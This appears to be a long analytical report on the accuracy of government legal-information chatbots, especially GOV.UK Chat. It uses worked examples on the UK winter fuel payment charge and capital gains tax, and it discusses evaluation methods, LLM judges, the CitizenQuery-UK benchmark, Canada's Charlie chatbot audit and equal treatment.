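The index of pages also has to keep up with the law. *Message Queue consumption*, one of the team's technical notes, explains how. Whenever a department publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends a message, and the chatbot's software replaces the old text in its index. It deletes pages that are not in English or that the department has withdrawn. If the software hits an error its developers did not anticipate, it discards the message and does not retry it, because a developer will have to fix the code first. Until then, the chatbot could keep answering from the old version of a page the department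 has already corrected.

A perfectly synchronised index can still contain old law if nobody has withdrawn the outdated page. In July 2024 the government announced that only people on means-tested benefits would get the winter fuel payment, and in June 2025 it restored the payment for other pensioners, so a page that was correct in the first winter is now wrong. Google's AI summaries have made this kind of mistake with company registration fees. In *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, Broome (2026) quotes an example from staff at the UK's trade department. A summary gave the cost of setting up a charity as £40 by post or £13 online, but the fees for registering a company had been £124 and £100 since February 2026, and the £40 postal fee had been out of date since 2024.

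The software then splits each page at its headings, which produced roughly 700,000 passages in the pilot. The team considered a Google search product that splits pages automatically, but it could only split them by size. Splitting by heading lets an answer link to the exact part of the page it came from, as the team noted in *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025).

A chatbot can misstate the law because a rule and its limits are often under different headings. The official guide, *Winter Fuel Payment*, states in its overview that people in Scotland cannot get the payment, but the opt-out instructions in its last chapter do not mention Scotland. When the guide is split into passages, each passage keeps the headings above it but not the text of neighbouring parts. A pensioner in Glasgow who asked how to opt out for 2026 could therefore have received the English deadline of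 20 September instead of the Scottish deadline of 19 October, and contacted the wrong office.

### Finding the right passages

When someone asks a question, an embedding model turns it into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The index holds a similar list for every passage, and the search returns the passages whose numbers are closest. A re-ranking step then adjusts the order by document type, so that current guidance should rank above, for example, an old announcement. The Government Digital Service reports in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that this approach handles differences in phrasing well, though some edge cases remain.

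A search may return passages that are close in meaning to a question but don't decide it in law. A question about a pension and a heating payment will bring up text about pensions and heating. An exemption for people on Universal Credit may settle the case, but it resembles the question much less. The search can also confuse similar schemes. Many people would call the winter fuel payment "my heating payment", which is closer to the name of the Scottish benefit, Pension Age Winter Heating Payment.

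Favouring recent pages creates a smaller problem, because people also ask about past years. The week that decides the exemption began on 15 September for the 2025 payment and on 21 September for 2026. Someone completing a tax return for the earlier year needs the 15 September date.

The chatbot also uses the user's previous messages to interpret each question. The official notice *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) advises users to clear the conversation before starting a new subject, because this makes the answers more accurate. Few people will think to do this. If a woman in Leeds asks about her mother's heating payment in Edinburgh and then about her own, the second answer could easily be based on Scottish rules.

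### Routing, writing and checking the answer

Before the system answers, a language model classifies the message and chooses a response from a fixed set. It distinguishes between greetings, requests for advice and questions that official guidance can answer. A question such as "Do I have to repay my winter fuel payment?" is hard to classify because it could be a request for advice or for information.

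If the message counts as a question for guidance, the model receives the retrieved passages with their headings and page descriptions. It is instructed to answer only from these passages and to cite the ones it uses. The Government Digital Service says this improves accuracy and stops the model from inventing links. The model can still combine a correct rule with one fact from the user and draw a conclusion that the passage does not support. It can also leave out a qualifier such as "usually". A citation lets users find the rule, but they have to work out for themselves whether the conclusion follows from it.

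The automatic checks mostly look for things other than legal errors. Before the system answers, one check looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick it into misbehaving. After it answers, a further call to a language model checks the text against a list of prohibited content. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* gives personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples, and DSIT's record adds tone, quality and advice in general. *Output guardrails* (2024) records that the team introduced this check that year, after testers exposed problems that the team did not think better instructions to the model could solve.

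None of those examples is an error of law. A checking model that compared the answer with the passages could catch some of them, such as a wrong figure or an unsupported conclusion, but not an exception that is also missing from the passages.

### Simplexity

Sometimes the official page itself is at fault. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title word for guidance that explains the law clearly and simply without pointing out its complexity or formally simplifying the law itself. In their essay for The Regulatory Review, they explain that an agency can do this by presenting unsettled law as clear, adding its own interpretation, or leaving out exceptions and requirements.

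In one of their examples, a recent graduate who has just started work at a large company asks the Internal Revenue Service's Interactive Tax Assistant whether she could deduct the cost of an MBA from her taxable income. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) retells this as a case of guidance too favourable to the user. US tax regulations can allow a deduction for education that improves the skills someone already uses at work, but not for education that qualifies them for a new trade or business.

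The cost of an MBA may or may not be deductible. The US Tax Court refused the deduction to a man who had worked only briefly before business school (*Link v. Commissioner*, 1988), but allowed it for a salesman whose work stayed much the same afterwards (*Allemeier v. Commissioner*, 2005). Since 2018, Congress has barred most employees from deducting such costs. A graduate who relied on a simple yes could enrol, claim the deduction and later have to pay the tax with interest.

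The winter fuel guide has the same fault. Its page *If your income is over £35,000* tells anyone over that limit that HMRC will take the payment back, and the guide never mentions the exemption for people on benefits. Yet HMRC's policy paper *Winter Fuel Payments charge* (2025) states that people on the listed benefits will not be liable, "regardless of their income".

Suppose a woman was receiving Pension Credit in September 2025 and cashed in a private pension the following January. Her total income for the year is £38,000, made up of £8,000 of State Pension and £30,000 of taxable money from the private pension. She is exempt from repaying because she was on Pension Credit in the relevant week. If she asked a chatbot whether she had to repay and it repeated the official page word for word, its answer would be wrong even though the page supported every statement in it.

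She might lose money as a result. The guide tells people over the limit who complete a tax return, "You must include your Winter Fuel Payment". But anyone who is exempt should leave it out, as the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that helps people who cannot afford a tax adviser, explains in *Winter fuel payment charge*. If she followed the official guide, she would pay a charge of £200 or £300 that she did not owe. Or she might opt out of the payment and miss it in later years too, unless she asked to opt back in.

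There is still a good case for simplifying the law. In the United States, the Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to explain the law in plain language. Blank and Osofsky accept that most people would find the statutes and case law difficult or impossible to understand, and that automated tools answer some questions accurately. They also acknowledge on the blog Procedurally Taxing that simplexity lets the tax authority explain tax law in ways the public is more likely to understand. A pensioner learns more from reading two short sentences about a charge than from giving up halfway through a complete account of it.

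An editor might leave out the winter fuel exemption, for example, because few people on means-tested benefits have an income over £35,000, whereas about 2.2 million people who get a winter payment are over the limit and have to repay. The Department for Work and Pensions also leaves exempt people out of the data it sends to HMRC, so HMRC will not normally change their tax codes. Most of them will never notice the omission, but it harms those who complete tax returns or opt out. A review of Blank and Osofsky's work, published on the legal scholarship review site Jotwell, makes a similar point about tax guidance in general, that simplifying does not always favour taxpayers and can treat different types of taxpayer unfairly.

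This defence works better for a web page than for a chatbot. Everyone reads the same page, so each exception makes it longer for readers it does not affect. A chatbot can ask whether someone gets Pension Credit and mention the exemption only if they do, but the exemption has to be in its sources. The Government Digital Service rules out fixes for particular questions because the chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages. The practical remedy is for the department to add a sentence to the page, so whoever runs a government chatbot needs a quick way to get other departments' pages corrected.

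### The £33,000 pension

LITRG tested GOV.UK Chat with common tax questions in May 2026 and published examples in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Some answers were good. When asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return, the chatbot correctly said that the threshold for savings income was £10,000, and added that other circumstances might still require a return.

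LITRG also posed as a woman with a £33,000 pension and asked whether she had to return "my heating payment". The chatbot replied that she did not have to repay the winter fuel payment. It had evidently compared £33,000 with the £35,000 threshold, but the threshold applies to total income, and she had given only her pension. Further down, the chatbot did suggest checking whether her income was over the limit and linked to the right guidance. LITRG worried that people would stop reading after the first line.

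The missing fact is the rest of her income. Even "my pension" is unclear, because many pensioners would use it to mean only their old employer's pension and not the State Pension, which can be about £12,000 a year. The payment is also not reduced gradually. Tax Adviser points out that someone with £35,000 keeps the entire payment, while someone with £35,001 loses all of it.

| What the £33,000 covers | Other taxable income | Total income | Result, if she is not exempt |
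|---|---|---|---|
| All her pensions | None | £33,000 | Keeps the payment |
| All her pensions | £2,000 of savings interest | £35,000 | Keeps the payment |
| All her pensions | £2,001 of savings interest | £35,001 | Repays all of it |
| Only her workplace pension | £12,000 of State Pension | £45,000 | Repays all of it |

The chatbot should have asked, "Does the £33,000 include your State Pension, and did you have any other taxable income that year, such as wages, rent or savings interest?" If the total came to more than £35,000, it would then need to ask whether she was on one of the five benefits in the September week. Asking in that order makes sense because most people under the limit then never have to discuss their benefits.

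If she did not want to give more details, the chatbot could still have given a correct answer with conditions:

> You keep your winter 2025 payment if your total taxable income from 6 April 2025 to 5 April 2026 was £35,000 or less. The total includes all your pensions, including the State Pension, and any other taxable income, such as wages, rent or savings interest. It does not include interest from an ISA or your partner's income. If the total was more than £35,000, HMRC will take back the whole payment through your tax code or tax return, unless you were getting Pension Credit, Universal Credit, Income Support, income-based Jobseeker's Allowance or income-related Employment and Support Allowance in the week starting 15 September 2025.

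This answer is longer than the chatbot's "no", but a reader who stops after its first sentence knows that her pension alone does not settle the question.

### The house given to a sister

LITRG also asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, and the chatbot answered that it would not. UK tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so a person who gives away a house that has risen in value can owe tax on the increase even though they received nothing for it.

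If a woman buys a second home for £150,000 and gives it away when it is worth £250,000, her gain is £100,000, ignoring costs. After the £3,000 annual allowance, she would owe £23,280 if she paid the higher rate of 24% on the whole gain, and she would usually have to report the gain and pay within 60 days. If the house had been her only home for as long as she owned it, she would normally owe nothing. The chatbot therefore needed to ask whether she had always lived there, and then what the house had cost and what it was worth now.

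The model may have misapplied a rule about spouses. Gifts between a husband and wife who live together generally produce no immediate capital gains tax, and a model that retrieved a passage about this rule could have applied it to a sister. LITRG did not investigate the cause. The error is more serious than the one about the heating payment because much more money is at stake and a gift of a house is hard to undo.

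Each answer is correct for some users, whereas the MyCity chatbot was wrong for everyone when it said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. A reviewer who was thinking only of a low-income pensioner or an owner-occupier might have approved both answers.

### What to do when a fact is missing

A chatbot that lacks a fact it needs can refuse to answer. This prevents a wrong answer but leaves the person without help, and some people will take a refusal to mean they have no claim. In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service reports that some people in the web pilot got no answer because of how they had phrased the question. After improvements, the chatbot answered 88% of questions within its scope.

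Safety checks add to the refusals. In the 2025 pilot, the software rejected any question that contained a phone number or an email address. This protects privacy, but it would also reject a question from a pensioner who pasted in an HMRC letter that included a helpline number. Refusal makes most sense where the law is unsettled or a mistake would do serious harm, and it should come with the name of someone who can help.

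A partial answer is usually more useful than no answer. GOV.UK Chat gives one when official guidance covers only some of what the user asked, but the user may take it for a complete answer. The chatbot's answers that assessors marked as inaccurate often dealt with only part of the question. The heating payment answer contained the necessary warning, but only after a "no" that the warning should have replaced. Moving the condition to the first line takes almost no effort, so a public body should do it even if it does nothing else.

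Clarifying questions can help a chatbot give an answer that fits the person. The Government Digital Service added them after the web pilot, for use when a question was ambiguous. It reports the 88% answer rate alongside this change, but the figure does not separate their effect from that of other improvements. It also measures how often the chatbot answers, not whether the answers are right.

LITRG ran its test two months after that report, and the chatbot still answered the £33,000 question outright. This is probably because the question is clear as English but lacks a fact that the law requires, which only someone who knows the law would notice. To make a chatbot ask for such facts reliably, staff would have to list the conditions of each rule. That is too much work for the whole of GOV.UK, but feasible for the few dozen benefits and taxes that people ask about most.

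A tool that asks users questions can still give wrong answers if it asks the wrong questions. The Interactive Tax Assistant asks a fixed series of questions, but Blank and Osofsky found that it got some deductions wrong, including those for work clothes, medical expenses and gifts to charity. According to Procedurally Taxing, it had asked too few questions and omitted some legal requirements.

A rules engine is a program that contains the law as executable code. It takes the facts of a case and applies the conditions in order. The winter fuel charge needs only a few lines:

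```
if on_listed_benefit_in_september_week:
    charge = 0
elif total_income > 35000:
    charge = winter_payment
else:
    charge = 0
```

The program always gives the same result for the same facts, and a lawyer can check every branch of its code before launch, whereas nobody can check in advance every answer a language model might compose. The code also specifies which facts the program needs. If the user has not given her total income, the program cannot finish, so the chatbot has to ask for it.

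HMRC already offers an online calculator for the charge. It expected to spend £10.4 million on computing in the first year, a figure that also covers changes to its tax systems, written guidance and extra staff. The main weakness of such a tool is that people may enter the wrong figures. In February 2026, HMRC's *Paying back the Winter Fuel Payment* (2026) told users to include "interest from savings" without mentioning that interest from an ISA, a tax-free savings account, does not count. A pensioner with £34,500 of pensions and £600 of ISA interest could enter £35,100 and wrongly conclude that she had to repay, unless the calculator prevented the mistake.

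GOV.UK Chat answers only from published guidance, so it can send people to the calculator but not run it for them. For the most common benefits, a better design would have the language model collect the facts in conversation, show them to the user for confirmation, pass them to a rules engine and then explain the result. GOV.UK Chat has not yet combined the two programs, so this proposal is based on how they work rather than on results from the service. The Government Digital Service is experimenting with AI agents that could combine them.

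Rules engines work well for amounts, dates and lists of benefits. They are much less suitable for legal tests that call for judgment, such as whether an MBA prepares someone for a new trade or whether two people live together as a couple. Code that answered those questions with yes or no would be another form of simplexity. For such questions, the chatbot should explain what the decision depends on and offer to connect the user with a member of staff.

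## Measuring whether the answers are right

Nobody can read all of a generative chatbot's answers in advance, so staff have to ask it questions, mark a sample of its answers and use the sample to estimate how accurate the rest are. The resulting accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which questions staff asked and who wrote the correct answers used to mark the chatbot.

### Choosing questions and writing the answer key

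The best test questions are ones people have really asked. A public body can collect them from helpline calls, letters and website searches before launch, and from the chatbot's own logs afterwards, once it has removed personal details. Real users leave out facts and get the names of benefits wrong. A lawyer who invents questions tends to supply every fact the statute mentions, which makes the test too easy.

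But a random sample consists mostly of common, simple questions. Suppose that 95% of questions are routine and the chatbot gets 94% of them right, while the other 5% concern the loss of a benefit or a visa and it gets only 60% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 92%, which doesn't show how often it fails on the high-stakes questions. The team should therefore test extra questions from the high-stakes group and publish that group's score separately. It can do the same for each language the chatbot works in.

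A measured error rate can depend heavily on which questions are asked, as an American audit shows. In 2025, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service, sent staff unannounced to the service's walk-in offices to ask one of three tax questions. According to TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026), employees gave wrong answers in 28 of the 61 visits in which they provided full assistance. Twenty of those errors were on one question, about how to recover your share of a joint refund that was applied to your spouse's old tax debt.

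Legal experts should write the answer key from the statutes and case law rather than from the web pages that the chatbot uses. The Government Digital Service defines factual accuracy as agreement with GOV.UK. By that definition, a chatbot that repeated the winter fuel guide's omission about people on benefits would count as accurate. TIGTA's audit had a similar weakness. It marked employees' answers against the tax service's own question-and-answer tool, so it could not have detected an error in the tool.

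A list of points makes a better answer key than a model answer. For the question about the £33,000 pension, the list would include the £35,000 limit on total income, the other kinds of income that count and the exemption for people on benefits. It would rule out an unconditional yes or no, but accept a request for the missing income. It should also require the answer to state the condition first. At a forum on its guidance in May, HMRC (2026) agreed to investigate complaints that GOV.UK Chat gave a definite answer before the context. If two experts write the list separately and disagree, the law may be unsettled, in which case the right answer is to explain what the outcome depends on.

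The team needs to keep part of the test hidden from the developers, who would otherwise end up improving the chatbot only on the test questions. The team should also ask the chatbot each question several times, since its answers can vary.

### Separate scores, weighted by harm

An answer is accurate if nothing in it contradicts the law, and complete if it contains every point the key requires. Markers should score these separately from groundedness and from the answer rate, which is the share of questions within the chatbot's scope that it answers. Each kind of failure needs a different repair. If an answer is wrong and ungrounded, the language model has added something, and developers can change its instructions or replace the model. If the answer is wrong but grounded, the problem is in the search or on the official page. If the answer is accurate but incomplete, the chatbot may only need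 to ask a clarifying question.

Evaluations should report accuracy and answer rate together, because a chatbot can improve one while the other gets worse. For example, a chatbot might answer all of 1,000 questions and get 800 right, an accuracy of 80%. If its developers then made it refuse the 200 hardest questions, half of which it had been getting right, it would get 700 of the remaining 800 right. Its accuracy would rise to 87.5%, but 100 fewer people would get a correct answer.

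A simple accuracy score also counts all errors equally. GOV.UK Chat's mistake about a heating payment could cost a pensioner a few hundred pounds, while its mistake about giving away a house could cost more than £20,000. A team can account for this by weighting each type of error. The table compares two imaginary chatbots that each make 100 errors in 1,000 answers.

| Type of error | Weight | Errors by chatbot A | Errors by chatbot B |
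|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a minor detail, such as how long a claim takes | 1 | 80 | 40 |
| Causes a loss that the person can usually recover | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Causes a lasting loss, such as a missed deadline or an abandoned claim | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| **Total errors** | | 100 | 100 |
| **Weighted total** | | 255 | 640 |

Both chatbots are 90% accurate, but B does two and a half times as much harm. The harm weights are a matter of judgment, so the team should set them before it sees any results, preferably with advice from people who help claimants after things go wrong. It should also publish the raw counts so that others can apply different weights.

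### Using a language model as the judge

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model do most of it. This model receives the question, the answer key and the chatbot's answer, and rates how well the answer matches the key. The Government Digital Service used such models alongside manual marking in the 2025 pilot, with a private set of user questions and "ideal answers".

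Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, set out one such method in full. A language model splits the expected answer into K separate facts and the chatbot's answer into N separate claims. The judge then counts the claims that the expected answer supports, S. Precision is S/N, the share of the chatbot's claims that have support. Recall is S/K, with a maximum of 1, and is meant to show how much of the expected answer the chatbot covered. The final score, called F1, combines the two:

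```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

If the key contains five facts and the chatbot makes eight claims, four of them supported, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8 and F1 is about 0.62. The score would be the same whether the missing fact was a helpline number or the exemption that decided the case. Because recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the key, a chatbot could also get full recall by stating one fact five times.

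The results show some sign of this. One model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, made about 17 more claims per answer than the key contained, yet its average F1 of 0.87 is possible only if the judge found support for at least 77% of its claims. The expected answers averaged about 500 characters, too short to contain that many separate facts. Either the model often repeated itself or the judge was lenient. Majithia and colleagues did compare samples of 100 outputs with human judgments and found only minor differences on whether the key supported a claim.

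Judges have other known biases. In *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3*, the developer myndrws (2025) reports that automatic marking often failed good answers, apparently because they were longer or shorter than the reference answer. A judge may also favour its own answers. In the CitizenQuery tests, the small model Llama 3.1 8B judged answers and was also tested itself. It came third of eleven, and Majithia and colleagues warn that its score may be too high. The UK government's test software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, can use Amazon's Nova models as judges, which reduces this risk because GOV.UK Chat's answers come from Anthropic's Claude.

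To check a judge, experts should mark a few hundred of the same answers without seeing its verdicts. The useful figures are the share of wrong answers the judge catches and the share of right answers it fails. The overall rate of agreement is a poor guide because, if 90% of the answers are right, a judge that approves everything will agree with the experts 90% of the time without catching a single error.

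Suppose experts find 100 wrong answers among 1,000. The judge catches 70 of them and also fails 45 of the 900 right answers. It therefore reports 115 errors, an accuracy of 88.5%, which is close to the true 90% although it missed almost a third of the errors. Once the team knows the two rates (70% and 5%), it can correct the judge's figure on later tests:

```
true error rate = (reported error rate − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05)
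                = (0.115 − 0.05) / 0.65
                = 0.10
```

The correction works only while the new questions and answers resemble those the experts marked. It also cannot identify the 30 people who got wrong answers that the judge approved, so experts should still read every answer on subjects where mistakes do the most harm.

### GOV.UK Chat's pilots

The Government Digital Service has published more about its testing than most public bodies. In its first public pilot, on the web, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions, and the team scored 1,084 answers by hand. In the second, 641 people used the chatbot in the government's app for four weeks and asked 2,670 questions. The team reviewed the chatbot's answers to 1,338 questions that were within its scope.

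According to the Government Digital Service, accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics in the latest, and the answer rate reached 88%. Subject experts and automatic tools contributed to the accuracy scores. The published account does not link the 90% to either sample. If it came from all 1,338 answers in the second pilot, the 95% interval, roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the result, would be 88% to 91%. The figure for a single topic would be much less certain. For example, 45 right answers out of 50 on visas would give an interval of 79% to 96%.

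Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for content published on GOV.UK, so the 10% rated inaccurate includes incomplete answers as well as false ones. The split between them is not public, but the 10% overstates how many answers are false. However, an answer that repeats a mistake on GOV.UK counts as accurate, so some of the 90% may be wrong in law. LITRG found lower accuracy in its own, much smaller test of tax questions.

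The service also reports that 73% of app users who answered a survey found the chatbot useful, but that survey, from the app pilot, had only 45 responses. Even a large survey would be weak evidence of accuracy, since someone who is wrongly told she owes nothing will probably be pleased with the answer.

The two main figures are easier to understand together. If people ask 100,000 questions within the chatbot's scope and it answers 88% of them at 90% accuracy, the results are:

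- 79,200 accurate answers
- 8,800 inaccurate answers
- 12,000 questions with no answer

About 79% of the questions get an accurate answer. Trendall reports the government's view that the chatbot could handle up to half the queries at call centres that take around 100,000 calls a day. If 50,000 questions a day moved to the chatbot and it performed as it did in the tests, it would give 4,400 inaccurate answers a day.

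A system's accuracy may fall after its pilot. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) concerns a Home Office program that summarises asylum cases for staff. The campaign group found that error rates were higher in later spot checks than in the pilot, and that experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries from April to July. A public chatbot does a different task, but its users and sources also change after a pilot. The Government Digital Service monitors live conversations automatically and sends possible problems to staff for review.

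### Charlie, the Canadian tax chatbot

Canada's Auditor General tested both the staff and the chatbot of the national tax agency for the report *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). Staff answered general questions on individual tax accurately only 17% of the time. The auditors also put six tax questions to Charlie, the chatbot on the agency's website, two each on individual tax, benefits and business tax. Charlie answered two of the six accurately, while publicly available AI tools, which the auditors did not name, answered five.

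Six questions are very few. For samples this small, a suitable 95% interval is the Wilson interval, where n is the number of answers, p is the share that were right and z is 1.96:

```
( p + z²/2n  ±  z × √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) )  /  ( 1 + z²/n )
```

The table uses the Wilson formula for the results for Charlie and the public tools, and for TIGTA's visits as a comparison. The simpler formula in many textbooks gives an upper limit of 113% for five right answers out of six.

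| Test | Right answers | Share right | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | 2 of 6 | 33% | 10% to 70% |
| Public AI tools | 5 of 6 | 83% | 44% to 97% |
| US tax office staff, with full assistance | 33 of 61 | 54% | 42% to 66% |

Charlie's true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from very poor to mediocre. If Charlie and the public tools were equally accurate, a gap at least this wide would appear about a quarter of the time. The intervals also assume that the testers chose their questions or visits at random, which they did not. TIGTA states that its results cannot be projected to other visits. The audit of Charlie is a good reason to test the chatbot properly, but it does not show that public AI tools are better at Canadian tax law.

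The finding about staff is much stronger, even though the agency objected to the size of the sample. The Canada Revenue Agency's briefing for parliament's public accounts committee, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), describes 167 calls about individual tax as a small number. The 167 calls also covered benefits and business tax, so the individual tax figure rests on fewer. But even if it came from only 50 answers, the interval would be about 9% to 30%, and no accuracy in that range is acceptable.

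The audit contains less information about the agency's generative chatbot, which has been replacing Charlie. The chatbot, still in a trial version, answered more than 1.5 million questions between April and August 2025. The agency planned to expand its sources from 6,000 web pages to over 18,000 by early November. The agency gave the committee figures on use, reporting 1.1 million conversations, 243% more than in the same months of the previous year. Such a count is not evidence of accuracy, because a person who gets a bad answer and asks again adds to it. Tests on the 6,000 pages would not establish how the chatbot performs with 18,000 either, because a larger collection contains more passages that resemble a question without answering it.

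### The CitizenQuery-UK benchmark

A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing systems. Majithia and colleagues at the Open Data Institute (a London research body) and several American institutions built one called CitizenQuery-UK. It contains 22,066 questions about British government services, so sampling error is a minor problem. The main doubts concern the answer key.

A language model called Qwen 2.5 wrote both the questions and the expected answers from 2,781 pages of GOV.UK. It wrote as people of different ages, incomes and levels of education, in a style modelled on real posts from forums such as Reddit. Three people reviewed 100 of the question-and-answer pairs twice. For scoring, Majithia and colleagues assume that every expected answer is a perfect account of the official text. This is a strong assumption, because a language model wrote the answers and people did not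 check most of them. If the official page omits an exception, the expected answer will probably omit it too.

The study tested eleven models, most of them on 7,355 questions and the four ChatGPT models on 500. The table gives the F1 scores of four of the eleven when given no examples of good answers.

| Model | Mean F1 | Median F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
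| Llama 3.1 8B (also the judge) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 |

A mean of 0.87 is an average of partial marks, not the share of answers that were right, and an answer with a high mark can still be wrong in the one sentence that matters. The spread of scores is more informative. At least half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored 0.96 or more, but its mean was 0.81. It follows from the published figures that the worst quarter of its answers averaged below 0.5. A user has no way to tell whether her answer is in that quarter, since the models declined to answer fewer than 1.5% of questions.

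The Open Data Institute published some of the errors. In an answer to a pregnant woman, one model wrongly described the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland. Another wrongly listed a court order as a requirement for adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate. A small charity got a tax deadline from a model without first being asked about its legal form. The benchmark would give a model little or no credit for asking that question, because each test is a single question and answer.

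Shorter answers can score worse than longer ones. When Majithia and colleagues showed the models three examples of the style they wanted, six models made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower. A public body that shortens its chatbot's answers to make them easier to read should repeat its accuracy test.

These models answered from memory, without searching GOV.UK, and newer models have since appeared. The results are most relevant to people who ask a general-purpose assistant about government. The benchmark did not test GOV.UK Chat, although its team reports that it scores higher than widely used assistants on such questions. A body that runs its own chatbot would probably find the benchmark's large collection of questions most useful, and lawyers could write a better answer key for them.

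### Staff as the standard

Many defenders of government chatbots argue that the fair comparison is with human staff. Before GOV.UK Chat's wider launch, Ian Murray, then minister for digital government, told The Times that it was "much more accurate than the human context", as quoted in Bearing & Course Advisory's *AI is exposing the organisation*.

The Canadian audit strongly supports this argument. When the auditors called with general questions, staff answered accurately 56% of the time on benefits and 54% on business tax, and only about a third of the answers in either area were complete. In 2024–25, people who chose to speak to an agent waited 31 minutes on average, and the agency sent 8.6 million calls to its automated service without offering an agent. For those callers, the alternative to a chatbot with 90% accuracy may be no answer. If a public body refuses to launch a chatbot until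 it is perfect, they have to keep relying on the helpline.

But the 90% and the 17% come from different countries, with different questions and marking rules. Even within the Canadian audit, accuracy varied greatly with the questions. In a sample of 153 real recorded calls, staff were accurate on 50% of general questions about individual tax, three times the rate in the auditors' own calls, and on 93% of questions about the caller's own account. Bearing & Course Advisory, a consultancy, adds that staff can ask for more information, notice an exception or pass the caller to a specialist, so comparing single answers omits much of what they do. To support the minister's claim, a test would have to give helpline staff and the chatbot the same questions and have experts mark both against the same key.

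Critics also reply that a chatbot repeats its mistake to everyone who asks, whereas an official's mistake affects one caller. Staff errors repeat too, and one question caused most of those found in the American visits. But officials differ, so if half of them misunderstand a rule, a caller who is unsure can ring again and has a fair chance of hearing the right answer, and the conflicting answers may alert her to the problem. If a chatbot's source page omits an exception, everyone the exception protects is likely to get the same wrong answer, however often they ask. A chatbot that is as accurate as staff gives the same number of wrong answers overall, but they fall more heavily on particular groups, such as pensioners who receive benefits and have cashed in a pension.

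Because a chatbot repeats its answers, correcting one page can correct the answer for everybody who asks later. Retraining thousands of human agents is much harder. The Canadian agency spent over 130,000 hours evaluating calls in 2024–25, which led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training. The auditors also found that after one evaluation identified a wrong answer, nobody contacted the caller to correct it.

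Staff accuracy is therefore a sensible benchmark for judging whether launching a chatbot would leave the public better off, but a poor standard for the answers themselves. The Auditor General treated 17% accuracy as a failure to give taxpayers the information they were due, not as normal performance that a machine need only exceed.

### What error rate the law allows

No general rule of administrative law sets an acceptable percentage of wrong answers. Canada's Taxpayer Bill of Rights promises complete, accurate, clear and timely information, with no allowance for a share of inadequate answers. The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting a number. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and their providers to declare that level in the instructions for use, but it does not define "appropriate".

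English courts largely reject statistics when they judge the content of guidance. In *R (A) v Home Secretary*, the Supreme Court held that its test for unlawful guidance did not depend on how many people would make mistakes. By that reasoning, accuracy in 90% of a chatbot's answers would not excuse an unlawful instruction in the other 10%. But the Court had a single published document in mind, and it is uncertain how a judge would treat a chatbot that states a rule correctly to nine users and incorrectly to the tenth.

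Courts and legislatures accept some errors when they judge a whole procedure. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that due process did not require a hearing before the government stopped a man's disability benefits. It weighed his interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the cost to the government. Under a law Congress passed in 2025, states whose payment error rate in food assistance is 6% or higher are due to pay part of the benefit costs, starting in the 2028 fiscal year. This threshold only affects how the federal and state governments share costs, and a household that receives too little can still appeal, however low its state's error rate is.

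A public body therefore has to set its own limits, which should be stricter for more harmful errors. It might accept that 5% of answers omit a minor detail, but it could hardly accept that 5% tell eligible people not to apply. Proving that serious errors are rare takes a large test. If experts find no serious errors in n answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. So 300 answers without a serious error show only that the rate is probably below 1%, and getting below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Few public bodies can afford to test that many answers for every benefit. Where they cannot, the chatbot should state the rule with its conditions and offer a member of staff instead of telling users whether they qualify.

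## Testing whether people are treated equally

A chatbot can have a good overall accuracy score and still give poor answers to a minority of users. Equal treatment has three requirements. People with the same facts should get the same answer, however they word the question. No group that equality law protects, such as disabled people or an ethnic minority, should get worse answers than everyone else. And nobody should lose a service because they cannot use a chatbot. Each requirement needs its own test, because a chatbot can meet one and fail another. For example, a chatbot that gives every Spanish speaker the same incomplete answer is consistent, but it treats them worse than English speakers. Even if it worked equally well in ten languages, it would not help people without an internet connection.

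### The same facts in different words

In British law, inconsistency alone is rarely enough to win a case. The UK Supreme Court held in *R (Gallaher Group) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018) that equal treatment is not a separate ground of judicial review, so a claimant has to show that the difference was irrational or otherwise unlawful. American courts can set aside agency action that treats like cases differently without a good reason, but they normally review only final action, and a chatbot's answer is seldom final action. Finland's Administrative Procedure Act is broader and requires authorities to give equal treatment to everyone who deals with them, whether or not the authority makes a decision.

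The wording of a question can determine whether the user hears about an exception. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) is a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation and extremism. The institute put questions about American elections to six general-purpose chatbots, none run by a government. In one example, Utah requires a four-digit identification number on postal ballots, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without one by checking the signature.

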